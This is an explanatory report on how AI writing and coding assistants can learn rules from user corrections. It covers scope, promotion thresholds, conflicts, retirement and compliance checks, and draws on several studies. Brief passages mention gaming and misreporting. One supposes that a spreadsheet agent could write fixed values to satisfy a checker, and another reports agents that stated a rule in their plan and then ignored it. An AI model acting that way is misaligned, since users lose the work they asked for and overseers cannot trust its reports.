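Zhou and colleagues tested this decision directly. Their system, TellOnce, processes each message from the user as follows:

1. Look for a possible correction in the message alone, and continue if in doubt.
2. Read the recent conversation to find out what words like "that" refer to, without taking any new requirements from it.
3. List what the user rejects, what they still accept and what lasting behaviour they may want, with exact quotations from the message.
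4. Check this interpretation against the user's words and the existing rules. If a reference is still unclear, look up as many as five passages from the same session and try once more.
5. If the behaviour and its scope are clear, store them with any conditions and exceptions and the feedback that supports them. Otherwise, create no rule.

The instruction "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" temporarily limits which outside software packages the agent may use. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" creates a rule for the project immediately, even if the user has never complained about this before. "Be detailed this time" leaves a stored preference for short answers unchanged, while "from now on, be more detailed" changes it.

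Requiring exact quotations protects well against rules that are broader than the user meant. For example, the comment "too stiff for Dana" contains no words that support the rule "greet all customers by first name". But a silent edit contains no words about scope, so the method needs adjusting for correction A. The simplest adjustment is to ask the employee how widely the edit applies. After a change to a greeting, the assistant could offer "just this letter", "all customers" and "everyone" as one-click answers. If the employee ignores the question, the system can keep the edit as a candidate rule with an unconfirmed scope.

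To test these decisions, Zhou and colleagues phrased 24 behaviours that users had often asked for in eight ways each, making 192 instructions. TellOnce rejected all 48 instructions that applied only to the current task and held back all 24 that asked for lasting behaviour without making clear when it should apply. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should have become rules. Two independent judges agreed that 105 of the 120 kept their intended behaviour, scope and conditions, so about one in eight was lost or changed. The choice of model also matters, since Claude Haiku 4.5 held back only 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

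Storing nothing wrongly in 72 cases is a good result, although the true error rate could be as high as about 4%. The instructions were probably easier than real ones, because the researchers worded each one to show how long it should apply, and people who are annoyed with a draft often leave that out.

Another test by Zhou and colleagues shows how hard it is to infer a preference that someone hasn't stated outright. They compared their simulated users with the real corrections of five AI researchers. The simulator objected at 95% of the points where a researcher had objected, but its objection matched the researcher's actual preference in only 67% of those cases. If a model that has a person's preference profile still gets the preference wrong in a third of these cases, a model that has only a few of their edits will probably do worse, which is a strong argument for collecting people's reasons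 along with their edits.

### Rules that spread too far

In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". When they added the feedback to the prompt, models also applied it where it wasn't relevant. Among the existing methods they tested, those that made models follow the feedback better where it was relevant also changed the models' behaviour more where it wasn't. A test that only checks whether a model follows a rule when it should would therefore favour the methods that over-apply it most.

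To address this, they used three kinds of request, which they illustrate with a user who wants code without explanations in reply to specific Python questions.

- **In-scope** requests should change, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python."
- **Near-scope** requests look related but should stay the same, such as "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?"
- **Out-of-scope** requests have nothing to do with the feedback, such as "When did the Haitian revolution begin?"

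Stephan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the in-scope and near-scope requests, then trained models to change their answers to in-scope requests and keep their original answers to all others. This reduced overgeneralisation by 30%, and the models followed the feedback about as well as they did when it was in the prompt. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones may be better at respecting a stated condition, but someone still has to write the condition down.

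The shop can use the same three kinds of request without training anything. To test a candidate rule for correction A, it could use a letter to Omar about a late parcel (in-scope), a letter to Omar's lawyer and a note to a colleague about Omar's parcel (both near-scope), and a product description (out-of-scope). It would generate each text several times with the rule and several times without it, because a model's output varies even when the prompt stays the same. If the colleague's note starts with "Hi Omar," the rule's scope needs rewriting. Near-scope requests are the most informative, since few rules about greetings will affect a product description.

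Systems that learn from their own mistakes can overgeneralise too. Liang and colleagues had an agent improve its written instructions for editing spreadsheets. The agent's software repeatedly saved formulas without calculating their results, so a checker that read the saved values found them empty. The agent could easily have learned to write fixed numbers instead, which would satisfy the checker but ruin the spreadsheet for someone who had asked for reusable formulas. The version that learned from both task scores and records of the agent's work included instructions to preserve such formulas and to check at least two examples before deciding how columns correspond. Its success rate was 57.2%, compared with 55.3% for the version without scores, but with only three runs of each, this difference could be chance.

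Rules can also be too narrow, and the severity of the correction should influence whether to risk making a rule too narrow or too broad. If the greeting rule covers too few letters, an employee has to retype a few words, but if it covers too many, a lawyer gets a letter that starts with "Hi Joanna", so it makes sense to start with a narrow scope. A broad rule makes more sense for the unfounded promise in D, because a narrow one would leave other customers waiting for calls, while a broad one would at worst occasionally remove a helpful sentence from a letter.

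### A template for rules

A well-formed rule needs five fields. The instruction should describe something a reader could check in the text, so "open with 'Hi' and the first name" is better than "be friendlier". The scope states which tasks and readers the rule applies to, and the exceptions list cases within that scope where it doesn't. The reason helps a model or manager decide cases that nobody foresaw. The source identifies the correction behind the rule, so someone can check whether the rule goes further than the evidence.

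The two lessons in D have different scopes, so each needs its own rule.

| Field | A: greeting | D: promise of contact | D: receipt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Open with "Hi" and the customer's first name. | Promise that someone will contact the customer only if the request or order record shows that someone has arranged it. | Tell the customer everything that the current returns policy requires them to enclose. |
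| Scope | This employee's letters to individual customers about orders and refunds | All letters to customers, from any employee | Letters that tell a customer how to return goods |
| Exceptions | Letters to lawyers; customers whose first name is not on file (both to be confirmed) | None known | None known |
| Reason | Not given; probably a friendlier tone | A customer who expects a call may wait instead of returning the goods. | An incomplete parcel may delay the refund. |
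| Source | Dana's letter: "We are pleased to inform you that" became "Hi Dana," | Dana's letter: the employee deleted "Our team will contact you shortly." | Dana's letter: the employee added "Please include the receipt." |

The greeting rule applies to one employee because only one employee made the edit. Its exceptions are guesses, labeled as such so that nobody attributes them to the employee. The reasons are also inferred, since the employee gave none. All three rules remain candidates until they meet the shop's standard for promotion.

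The receipt rule is that a letter about a return should list what the customer must send. The required items themselves belong in the policy. If the rule named a receipt, letters would still include a request for one after the shop started accepting an order number instead.

### Why facts need a different repair

For correction C, a rule such as "the return period is 30 days" would only copy a fact from the returns policy, and the copy would go out of date when the policy changed.

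The record of the correction usually shows what to repair instead.

| What the record shows | Likely problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The policy supplied to the model said 60 days, but the shop's current policy says 30 | The model had an old document | Replace the document and check other letters written from it |
| The model had no policy | It guessed | Supply the policy with every request about returns |
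| The policy gave 60 days for most goods and 30 for sale items | The model didn't know that Dana had bought a sale item | Add that detail to the order information |
| The policy said 30 days | The model misread or ignored it | Add a rule to copy the period from the policy, and to leave a marked gap if the policy is missing |
| The current policy says 60 days and no exception applies | The employee made a mistake | Write to Dana again and tell the employee |

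Only one of these problems calls for a rule of behaviour, and that rule doesn't contain the number 30. The first two would also cause errors in other letters until someone repaired the source, no matter how many rules the shop had.

Memory systems are still not reliable enough to make copied facts safe. Liang and colleagues tested theirs with questions whose answers depended on the newer of two contradictory statements. They removed the dates from the model's input to test whether the system could resolve the conflicts by cleaning up its memory in advance. With GPT-5-mini and the clean-up, the system correctly answered 92% of questions about a single fact, but only 25% of those that required several linked facts. Dana's return deadline depends on both the return period and the delivery date, so working it out for a letter is closer to the harder kind of question.

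If a very small shop has no written policy to correct, C is a good reason to start one, with a line that gives the return period, the goods it covers, the date and who confirmed it.

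## Deciding which rules to keep, revise and retire

If the shop promotes one of the three candidate rules from Dana's letter too early, one employee's accidental edit may spread to every letter. If it waits too long, employees keep retyping the same words and some customers keep receiving letters with the same mistakes. There are five main policies for deciding when to promote a rule.

| Policy | Suits | Main weakness |
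|---|---|---|
| At once | Explicit requests, such as "from now on, use first names" | Turns accidental edits into rules |
| After a set number of repeats | Habits of style | Rare errors may never reach the number |
| On severity alone | Errors that should not happen twice | A serious correction can still produce a bad rule |
| After a trial with no effect on output | Preferences that come up often | Takes too long for rare situations |
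| On human approval | Rules that affect everyone, or involve money or safety | Takes time, and busy people approve things without reading them |

A system can reasonably promote a rule at once when someone has asked for it. With Cursor's code reviewer, Bugbot, a developer can write "@cursor remember" and a fact in a comment on any code change, and the tool will apply the fact to later reviews, according to Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation. A silent edit contains no such request, so a system that learns from edits needs other evidence.

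### Counting repeats

The most common evidence is repetition. Suppose the shop promotes a rule once an employee has made the same kind of correction in three of ten sessions, where a session is one sitting with the writing assistant. Suppose also that the rule is false. The employee has no such preference, but in 10% of sessions they happen to make an edit that looks like it. If the sessions are independent, the chance of exactly j such sessions out of ten is

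P(j) = C(10, j) × 0.1^j × 0.9^(10 − j),

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j sessions from ten. This gives 34.9% for no matching sessions, 38.7% for one and 19.4% for two. Together these come to 93%, so the false rule has a 7% chance of reaching three. If one match were enough, its chance would be 65%.

The same formula gives the chance that a real preference passes.

| Matches needed in ten sessions | False rule, matched by chance in 10% of sessions | Real preference, corrected in 20% of sessions | Real preference, corrected in 50% of sessions |
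|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 26% | 62% | 99% |
| 3 | 7% | 32% | 95% |
| 4 | 1% | 12% | 83% |

Waiting for three corrections looks like a good choice for a habit such as the greeting. If the employee corrects it in half their sessions, the third correction comes in the sixth session on average, so the delay makes them retype or delete about 21 words.

A threshold of three promotes only 7% of false rules, but they can still make up a much larger share of the rules promoted. Suppose an employee's edits suggest 100 rules, of which 20 are real habits of the frequent kind and 80 are accidents. A threshold of three would promote about 19 of the real rules and 6 of the false ones, so nearly a quarter of the active rules would be wrong. With a threshold of one, 52 of the 72 active rules would be wrong. A count is therefore a useful filter, but a manager should still review the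 rules that pass it.

The count also needs a time limit. Over 30 sessions instead of ten, a false rule has a 59% chance of reaching three matches, and if the count never resets, nearly every accident will eventually become a rule. Matches from the same week may also be misleading. The formula doesn't account for an employee who spends several days answering complaints about one faulty kettle, making the same edit in every session and never again.

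A preference can also look rare just because the situation is rare. Suppose the employee writes to lawyers in two sessions out of ten and changes the greeting to a surname both times. The preference then appears in only two of ten sessions, well short of the threshold, even though it appears every time it could apply. For rules with a narrow scope, it is fairer to count only the sessions where the rule could apply, although two letters are still little evidence.

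### Giving severe errors their own path

Waiting for repeated corrections works badly for dangerous errors. A grave error that employees correct in 10% of sessions has the same 7% chance of passing the threshold as an accident, because a count doesn't measure severity. If the count never reset, the third correction would come after 30 sessions on average. If employees catch half of the errors, about three customers will have received the wrong information by then.

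Severity should therefore lower the amount of evidence that a rule needs. Let q be the probability that a rule is right, b the harm that a right rule prevents each time it applies, and c the harm that a wrong rule does. Promotion is worthwhile on average if q × b is greater than (1 − q) × c, or

q > c / (b + c).

The multipliers from translation quality scoring (1 for minor, 5 for major, 25 for critical) can serve as rough measures of harm. The rule against promising contact prevents a major error and at worst removes a helpful sentence, which is a minor one. It is worth promoting if its chance of being right is above 1 / (5 + 1), or 17%. The greeting rule prevents a minor annoyance and at worst causes another, so its chance of being right must be above 50%.

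This also shows why severity alone is a poor basis for keeping a rule: the evidence a rule needs depends as much on the damage it could do as on the error that led to it. Correction C was critical, but the rule "the return period is 30 days" could itself cause a critical error if the return policy changes. With a weight of 25 on both the error it prevents and the error it could cause, the rule needs a 50% chance of being right, the same as the greeting rule.

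A shop could combine severity and recurrence as follows.

| Severity | First time in ten sessions | Second time | Third time or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Discard | Keep as a candidate | Promote |
| Minor | Keep as a candidate | Keep as a candidate | Promote |
| Major | Send to a person | Send to a person | Promote |
| Critical | Send to a person | Send to a person | Send to a person |

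"Discard" means the software drafts no rule, but the correction stays in the log and still counts if the employee makes it again. "Promote" activates the rule only for the employee whose edits support it. Extending it to the whole shop should require similar corrections from other employees or a manager's decision. Someone will usually respond to a major correction the first time, but the software promotes the rule automatically on the third in case nobody has looked at the queue. Critical corrections always go to a person because the remedy is often to repair a document rather than write a rule.

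In Dana's letter, the greeting (A) remains a candidate rule, and the software discards the change from "may" to "can" (B). The changes to the return period (C) and the last sentence (D) go to the manager, who would probably correct the policy document in response to C and, the same day, approve the rule against unfounded promises in response to D.

Two kinds of correction should bypass the table. An explicit request for a lasting rule does not need to be repeated if the person making it has the authority to do so. A correction that contradicts an active rule should go to a person whatever its severity, because either the rule or the correction may be wrong.

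### Trying out a rule before using it

While a rule is still a candidate, the software can check whether the rule would have been right for each new letter in its scope by comparing the draft with the employee's final version.

| The draft | The employee | Evidence about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | Changes it to comply | Strong support |
| Breaks the rule | Leaves it alone | Weak evidence against, since they may not have noticed or cared |
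| Complies | Leaves it alone | Very little either way |
| Complies | Changes it so that it no longer complies | Strong evidence against |

Suppose the greeting rule covers 20 letters during a trial. Eighteen drafts open formally, and the employee changes 13 of them to "Hi" and leaves five. Someone should read those five before deciding what to do with the rule. If all five went to customers writing to the shop for the first time, the rule needs an exception. If they have nothing in common, the employee was probably too busy to change them.

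A trial like this is safe because it leaves the letters unchanged, but for the same reason it can't show how the model will behave once the rule is in its instructions. The shop still needs to test that with drafts for requests near the edge of the rule's scope.

Rule Repository, which checks coding agents' work against written rules, can turn repeated corrections into new rules. Its *Correction-to-Rule Flywheel* describes a program that groups similar corrections from the last 14 days every morning. If a group contains at least three corrections and the system's average confidence in them is above 0.8, a model drafts a rule from them. A maintainer approves or dismisses the draft with one click. An approved rule starts in "shadow mode", in which the system applies it to code changes without blocking any. The system promotes the rule automatically if it proves accurate.

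This order is sensible because the count filters out most accidents before they reach the maintainer, and the trial can catch some of the maintainer's mistakes. But the grouping step does not factor in severity. An error that appears once a month can't produce three corrections within 14 days, however dangerous it is, so a team that copied this design would need a separate route for serious errors.

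GitHub's *CorrectionOps* applies similar caution to automated decisions such as labelling bug reports. The system saves each prediction with the version of the instructions that produced it, then compares the prediction with what people later decided. An ordinary program makes the comparison, and a language model looks for patterns in the results. The model may draft a change to the instructions for people to review, but only when "the grouped evidence is strong enough", a threshold GitHub leaves each team to set. GitHub also advises teams not to let the system change real records until its predictions have proved reliable enough. This tests the whole system rather than a single rule.

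### Bugbot's learned rules

Bugbot chooses its rules mainly by testing candidates on new code changes. Zhao explains that it can activate a candidate when enough signal supports it, and can disable an active rule that consistently receives negative signals. Cursor doesn't publish how much signal a candidate needs to become active. Developers can also edit or delete rules themselves, and can generate a first set from a project's history instead of waiting for new feedback.

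The 44,000 rules from 110,000 repositories show that the process works at scale, but not that the rules improve reviews. Zhao doesn't say how many of the rules are active. When Bugbot left beta in July 2025, developers had fixed 52% of the bugs it reported by the time they merged the change, and by April 2026 this rate had risen to 78%. Zhao credits the increase entirely to offline experiments, in which Cursor altered the tool and kept the changes that raised the rate. To measure the effect of learned rules, Cursor would need to switch learning on for a random half of willing repositories and compare them with the rest.

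Cursor shows teams how many problems Bugbot reported under each rule and what share of them the team accepted. These figures are a good test of a rule that tells Bugbot to look for something. They probably work less well for a rule that tells Bugbot to stop reporting something, which is often what people want when they downvote. Such a rule produces few or no findings, so its acceptance rate can't show whether it is hiding a real bug. A rule that removes promises from letters has the same problem. The only way to find out whether it removes too much is to look at what the model would have written without it.

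Automatic promotion also makes it harder for a team to keep its rules in one place. In *API or Git-based workflow to promote Bugbot learned rules into repository rules*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user complains that learned rules exist only in Cursor's dashboard, while the team's other rules are in files with a full change history. The two sets can overlap or contradict each other. The user wants learned rules to arrive as proposals, with links to the comments behind them, and to stay inactive until a person approves them. This is one user's request, and the user reports no actual contradiction, but the concern is reasonable for any team that already has written rules.

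### Gradata's stages

Gradata, an open-source package that learns from pairs of drafts and their final versions, promotes lessons through three stages based on confidence. A new lesson starts as an "instinct", becomes a "pattern" when corrections in later sessions support it, and finally becomes a "rule". The documentation for version 0.2.0 lists the cut-offs for the three stages as 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, and version 0.4.0 used the same numbers. Version 0.6.0, from April 2026, keeps the stages and adds further tests before a lesson becomes a "rule". Users can approve or reject a promotion before it takes effect.

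The cut-offs are hard to interpret without knowing how much confidence each correction adds, and Gradata's documentation doesn't make that clear. In a demonstration in Gradata's *How it works*, three corrections create a lasting rule, while an example in the documentation for version 0.2.0 needs 12 corrections to reach a confidence of 0.92. For a preference that someone corrects in half their sessions, three corrections would take 6 sessions and 12 would take 24.

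The same documentation says that Gradata classifies each correction by severity when recording it, but gives no severity cut-offs for promotion. The component that measures severity also calculates edit distance, so "severity" may only mean the size of the edit. If so, the change from 60 days to 30 would rank among the least severe.

Lessons can also lose confidence, either because later corrections contradict them or because they are idle, and Gradata deletes instincts that fail in either way. What happens to a full rule is less clear. The diagram for version 0.6.0 shows no path from "rule" back to "pattern", although Gradata promises elsewhere that a rule which makes output worse will switch off automatically. In Gradata's own tests, the finished rules produced small gains, but those tests don't show whether the stages or the decay contributed anything. The website also illustrates the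 process with an edit from "Dear Sir" to "Hey" that leads to the rule "No em dashes". The mismatch is presumably a mistake on the page, but it shows why it is worth reading a rule before approving it.

### A deployment at Microsoft

*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) is the most detailed published account of a team maintaining such rules. Over four weeks and 11 recorded sessions, a Microsoft team used coding agents on a platform of more than 35 connected services and wrote down what it learned in a shared instruction file. The file started with 5 behavioural rules and had 10 after the first week, 16 after the second, and 18 after both the third and fourth. It also gained more than 15 coding standards and a 15-item checklist that the agents went through before submitting code.

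The team could make a rule from a single review comment. The engineer who received the comment asked, "Would this mistake plausibly recur in a different context?" If so, the comment became a rule, and if not, the engineer just fixed the code. A misunderstanding of how the company's software handles web connections would pass this test, but a typo would not. The test is quick, and it suits code review because the reviewer has usually explained what was wrong. It would be harder to apply to a silent edit. If an employee writes "Hi Dana" without explaining why, nobody can tell whether the same correction would be needed in a different context.

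Aggarwal and Ghalaty then tracked nine kinds of error for which the team had written rules. Each session after the team added a rule counted as one exposure for that rule, so a rule written in the first session had ten. They found no recurrences in 74 exposures. The result is encouraging, but weaker than it looks for several reasons.

Aggarwal and Ghalaty point out that they had no control group, so nobody knows how often the errors would have come back without the rules. If each kind of error would have appeared in only 2% of sessions anyway, the chance of seeing none in 74 exposures would still be 22%.

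The 74 exposures were not independent, because one session counted as an exposure for up to nine kinds of error. Even if they had been independent, the true recurrence rate could be as high as about 4% (3/74). There were only ten sessions after the first, and if the errors tend to occur together in the same sessions, the upper limit is closer to 26%.

Many exposures may also have given the agent no chance to make the error, since the counts match the number of later sessions regardless of what the agent did in them. Only four of the 11 sessions were mainly for writing new code, while others were for reviewing someone else's code or investigating failures. If only the four code-writing sessions count, there were at most 36 exposures and the upper limit rises to about 8%.

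The deployment also provides limited evidence about human corrections, since only 7 of the 18 behavioural rules came from human reviewers. Automated review tools supplied four, the agents' own analysis another four, and failures in running software the remaining three. Aggarwal and Ghalaty take the reviewers' 39% share as confirmation that human review is the best source of rules, but the number of rules from a source doesn't measure their quality, and rules learned from software failures may well be the most valuable.

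They also report that reviewers now spend more time on design than on small mistakes. Only five of 36 review comments were about mechanical errors or style, but there are no figures from before the team had the rules, so the comments can't show a change. The account is good evidence that a team can run such a process with ordinary tools, but it doesn't establish how much the rules achieve.

### Conflicts and exceptions

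The Microsoft team had one direct conflict between rules. Rule 1 required agents to close every resource of a certain type after using it. Rule 8 prohibited them from closing the web connections that a shared component manages. These connections are resources of that type, so no code could satisfy both. Someone noticed the conflict during a code review, and the team narrowed the scope of rule 1.

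That conflict was easy to resolve because the software framework works in only one way, so one rule was wrong for those connections. Conflicts of taste have no right answer, so if one employee opens with "Hi" and another with "Dear", the shop should give each their own rule unless it has a reason to want a single style. Aggarwal and Ghalaty describe a similar arrangement, with a shared file for the team and a separate one for a developer's personal rules.

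It is better to look for conflicts before promoting a rule than to wait for someone to notice them. Comparing every pair of rules soon becomes a lot of work, since 18 rules make 153 pairs and 200 rules make 19,900. But two rules can only conflict where their scopes overlap, so it is enough to compare a candidate with the active rules that cover overlapping tasks and readers. The clearest check is to write a request that triggers both rules. For example, if one rule requires first names for customers and another requires surnames for lawyers, a request for a letter to a customer who is also a lawyer would show what happens when both apply.

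Many apparent conflicts are exceptions that nobody has written down, and builders of expert systems had this problem decades ago. (An expert system is a program that makes decisions with rules written by people who know the subject.) Their rule sets became hard to maintain, because a change that fixed one case often broke others. In the late 1980s, Paul Compton and colleagues in Sydney developed a method called ripple-down rules, after struggling to maintain a system that interpreted thyroid tests. The expert never rewrites an old rule. They attach an exception to it, in these steps:

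1. Find the rule that gave the wrong answer. The greeting rule, for example, produced "Hi Joanna" in a letter to a customer's lawyer.
2. Retrieve the case that led to that rule, which here is Dana's letter.
3. List the differences between the two cases. Joanna is a lawyer and Dana is a customer, and Joanna's letter is also longer.
4. Ask the expert which difference justifies the new answer. The employee picks "the reader is a lawyer".
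5. Add the exception beneath the old rule, so that it applies only when the old rule would have applied and the new condition is also true.

If the employee later writes "Hi Joanna" to a lawyer they have known for years, that becomes an exception to the exception. Each fix affects only a small group of cases, and the original case keeps its right answer. The expert also only has to say how this letter differs from that one, which people find much easier than stating a complete theory of greetings.

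The method's drawback is repetition. If lawyers need different treatment in greetings, sign-offs and apologies, someone has to add the same exception in three places. The method also used conditions that a program could test exactly, such as whether a hormone level was above some value. A language model has to infer whether the reader is a lawyer, and it may be wrong. The shop can still adopt the method's most useful part by keeping the original letter with each rule and checking every proposed exception against it.

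### Merging rules without losing detail

Several rules about the same thing take up space and can contradict each other, so it makes sense to merge them from time to time. Keeping only the most useful one is easy to get wrong. At Microsoft, when two rules overlapped, the more specific one replaced the general one, which leaves some cases without a rule if the specific one doesn't cover them all. Suppose the shop has one rule to mention enclosures in all letters about returns, and another to mention the receipt in letters about returned shoes. Deleting the first would leave no rule for letters about other returned products. It is safer to keep both and apply the specific rule where they disagree.

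Another method is to have a model combine several rules into one general rule. Gradata does this when at least three rules are related. In an example from the documentation for version 0.4.0, it combines "use casual tone", "no sign-offs" and "short sentences" into "match Oliver's direct communication style". A model given only the merged rule couldn't tell that Oliver leaves out sign-offs, and a checker couldn't test a letter against that rule. In version 0.6.0, merged rules also state when they apply and when they don't, which helps with scope but doesn't restore lost instructions.

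The loss can be much greater when a model repeatedly rewrites all of its notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, studied agents that learn by keeping notes on how to carry out tasks in everyday apps. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens after 60 steps, and the agent completed 66.7% of its tasks. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens, and the success rate fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had achieved without notes. A single run doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that one bad rewrite can wipe out the benefit of everything a system has learned.

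As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose storing the notes as separate numbered entries. The model suggests additions or changes to individual entries, and an ordinary program puts them into the list, so unchanged entries keep all their detail. Each entry also has counters for how often it has helped or done harm, which give a reason to keep or drop it.

The shop can follow the same principle with a short list of rules. A model may propose merging rules, but the manager should see the old and new wording side by side, and the software should keep the old rules so that anyone can restore them. Before the change takes effect, the software should generate new drafts for the letters that led to the old rules. If Dana's draft promises a phone call again, the merged rule has lost part of what the old rules covered.

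### Retiring rules

Aggarwal and Ghalaty made it a principle to refine rules but not remove them. This caused no trouble over four weeks, when the file had fewer than 5,000 words. Over several years, though, the policies behind some rules will change, newer models will stop making some of the errors, and the file will become harder to check. A rule may also go unused although nobody retired it. Cursor limits the combined rules in a Bugbot review to 100,000 characters and may leave out some beyond that, although a developer can ask which ones it used.

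Deleting rules that seem idle is risky because they are hard to tell from successful ones. Once a rule stops the model from promising phone calls, employees no longer have to delete the promise, so the log contains no new corrections to support the rule. If the system treats a lack of corrections as a lack of use, it will retire the rule and the error will return. The system should instead measure use by how often tasks within the rule's scope come up.

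Rules against rare and serious errors need even more protection. If a situation arises in 10% of sessions, a system that deletes rules after ten idle sessions has a 35% chance of deleting the rule for that situation within the first ten. Automatic expiry is fine for minor preferences, such as greetings. For a rule that prevents a major or critical error, it is better to set a date for a person to check whether the policy behind the rule is still in force.

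Contradictions are better evidence against a rule than disuse, but one contradiction isn't enough. Suppose the greeting rule is right, but the employee overrides it in 10% of sessions for a good reason, such as writing a letter of condolence. A system that retired rules after one override in ten sessions would drop 65% of its good rules, while one that waited for three overrides would drop 7%. These figures match those for promotion because the calculation is the same. Before retiring the rule, someone should check whether the overrides have anything in common. If all three were in letters of condolence, the rule needs an exception and can otherwise stay. The system should react faster when following a rule could harm someone. For example, if an employee corrects a return period that a rule put into a letter, the system should suspend the rule immediately and ask a person to review it.

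A rule may also be right but no longer necessary. To find out, the software can generate test drafts without the rule, send none of them, and count how many break it. The best time for this test is after a change of model. If none of 30 drafts breaks the rule, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 10%. That rate is low enough to justify dropping a rule about greetings, but much too high to justify dropping one about unfounded promises.

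When the shop retires a rule because it was wrong, it may also need to correct letters that have already gone out. The record of each letter includes the rules that were active when the model wrote it, so the shop can list every letter the bad rule could have affected. If the rule gave a wrong return period, the shop should write to every customer on the list, but it doesn't need to do anything about a wrong greeting.

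## Making an agent follow the rules it has learned

A draft can break a rule that is correct, up to date and in the model's instructions. Suppose the manager has approved the rule against unfounded promises, and the next letter to Omar still ends with "We'll be in touch soon." The shop should first check whether the rule reached the model. If it didn't, the shop needs to repair the software that loads the rules. Storing the rule more carefully won't help if the model already had it.

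A rule can fail to reach the model because its file is too long. Claude Code can wait to load a rule file until the agent opens a file of a matching type. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), if such a rule file exceeds 40,000 characters, a model that can read 200,000 tokens at once receives only the beginning and a note to read the rest. The model may never receive a rule near the end, even though the team lists that rule as active.

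### Having a rule and obeying it

Zhou and colleagues used one programmer's corrections to measure the other problem, which they call the "access–compliance gap". They collected 32 long transcripts from about two months of daily work with coding agents, and found 142 cases where they could match a correction with behaviour that broke it. They turned 19 of these into test tasks and built the stores of rules and memories from the other 123. The tasks contain 29 checks, such as whether the agent removed its temporary files. The prompts didn't mention the preferences, so the agents could learn about them only from what the researchers supplied. The table gives the average for six models.

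| What the agent had | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus a checker that tested the agent's work against them | 70.1% |

Mem0 probably falls short partly because it may not retrieve the right memory. But agents given all 29 rules still broke 45%. Giving them only the relevant rules made no real difference, changing the rate by one percentage point, or less than a third of a check per model. Some agents acknowledged the correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then left it out of the finished work. Others treated the preference as less important than completing the task.

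The 16-point gain with the checker is large, but that condition also gave the rules explicit criteria, so the test can't isolate the checker's effect. Agents in that condition still broke three in ten preferences.

The first row shows that agents satisfied nearly a third of the preferences without knowing about them, so a high compliance rate may partly reflect what the model would have done anyway. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this from the effect of the rules. They gave 12 coding models tasks with 25 to 35 rules each, and labelled each rule by whether it went against what agents do without it. They based these labels partly on runs without the rule and partly on their own judgement. The models obeyed 72.1% to 85.9% of all the rules they had a chance to follow. Every model did worse on the rules that went against default behaviour, obeying 66.1% to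 78.6% of them.

Rules learned from corrections mostly belong in that group, because people rarely correct a model for something it already does right. A shop should therefore expect results closer to the lower figures. Those figures are still higher than the 55.0% in Zhou and colleagues' test, which used only preferences that the programmer had needed to repeat.

Where the shop puts a rule may also matter. In a small test with conflicting rules, Huang and colleagues found that models generally followed the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), project files and the user's request over descriptions of tools and skills. A rule about letters should therefore not go in the description of the tool that sends them.

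### Turning a rule into a check

TellOnce, a system by Zhou and colleagues, tries to turn each stored rule into a test of the agent's work. It handles each rule in one of four ways.

- **A code check**, if the rule applies everywhere, has no conditions or exceptions, and a program can decide whether the agent followed it. TellOnce supports only three kinds: required fields in a structured reply, word limits, and fields that must contain an exact value.
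- **A model check**, if someone has to interpret the text. A language model judges the work against written criteria.
- **Guidance only**, if the rule is clear but the system can't produce a reliable check. The agent sees the rule, but nothing tests it.
- **Inactive**, if the meaning is ambiguous. The agent doesn't see the rule at all.

TellOnce would use a model rather than code for the greeting rule, because the rule covers only one employee's letters and has an exception for lawyers. The rule against unfounded promises also needs a model, and that model needs the order record, because "Priya will ring you on Tuesday" is fine if someone has booked the call.

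For a model check, a language model first writes a specification, which states when the rule applies, what evidence the checker needs and what counts as a violation. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is a rule to keep comments that explain why code contains a workaround. The checker needs the versions of the file from before and after the edit. The work passes if the agent rewords the explanation, but fails if the agent deletes it and keeps the workaround. If the checker doesn't have the earlier version, it has to answer "unknown".

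The system then tests the check before using it:

1. The model that wrote the specification generates three to nine examples, including work that follows the rule, work that breaks it and work to which it doesn't apply.
2. In a separate call, a model decides whether the specification preserves the rule's meaning. It also labels the examples without seeing the intended labels.
3. If all the labels agree, the system runs the check on every example. It activates the check only if every result is right.
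4. If anything fails, the first model revises the specification, up to three times. After that, a clear rule becomes guidance only.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on 31 rules. Nineteen could not be checked from the available evidence, and the system correctly wrote no checks for them. Of the other 12, eight got a check that passed validation. Leaving some rules without checks is sensible because those rules can still guide the agent, whereas a faulty check could make it spoil good work.

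If a model invents the example letters, they will be easier than real ones. The main experiments also used the same model, GPT-6 Luna, for both roles in this process, so both calls may make the same mistake. If the model wrongly counts an automatic delivery notice as "contact" in the first call, it may well do so again in the second. The shop can reduce this risk by adding real letters to the examples. The correction log already supplies two, since Dana's draft breaks the rule against promises and her final version follows it.

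Even a validated check will raise false alarms. In a separate test, the model checker misjudged three of 48 pieces of work. At that error rate, if 10 of every 100 letters broke a rule, the checker would catch about nine of the 10 and wrongly flag about six of the other 90.

### What happens after a violation

TellOnce can intervene at three points. It can block an action before the agent takes it. After the agent has changed a file, TellOnce can report the problem but can't undo the change. Before the agent delivers its reply, TellOnce can send the reply back for revision and check the new version. For letters, the last point matters most, unless the agent can send mail by itself, in which case the check has to come before the agent sends the letter.

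The system asks for at most three revisions for each message from the user. If the agent still hasn't fixed the problem, the system delivers the work and records the violation. The agent can appeal once per delivery by giving evidence that the checker was wrong, and a separate model call decides the appeal. An "unknown" result doesn't hold up a reply, but it can't cancel an earlier violation either. These rules are reasonable for temporary files and greetings, but if the unresolved violation is a wrong return period, the shop should hold the letter for a person to review.

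The user's current request also overrides the learned rules. If an employee asks for a formal letter to Dana today, the agent should write one, and the checker shouldn't flag it.

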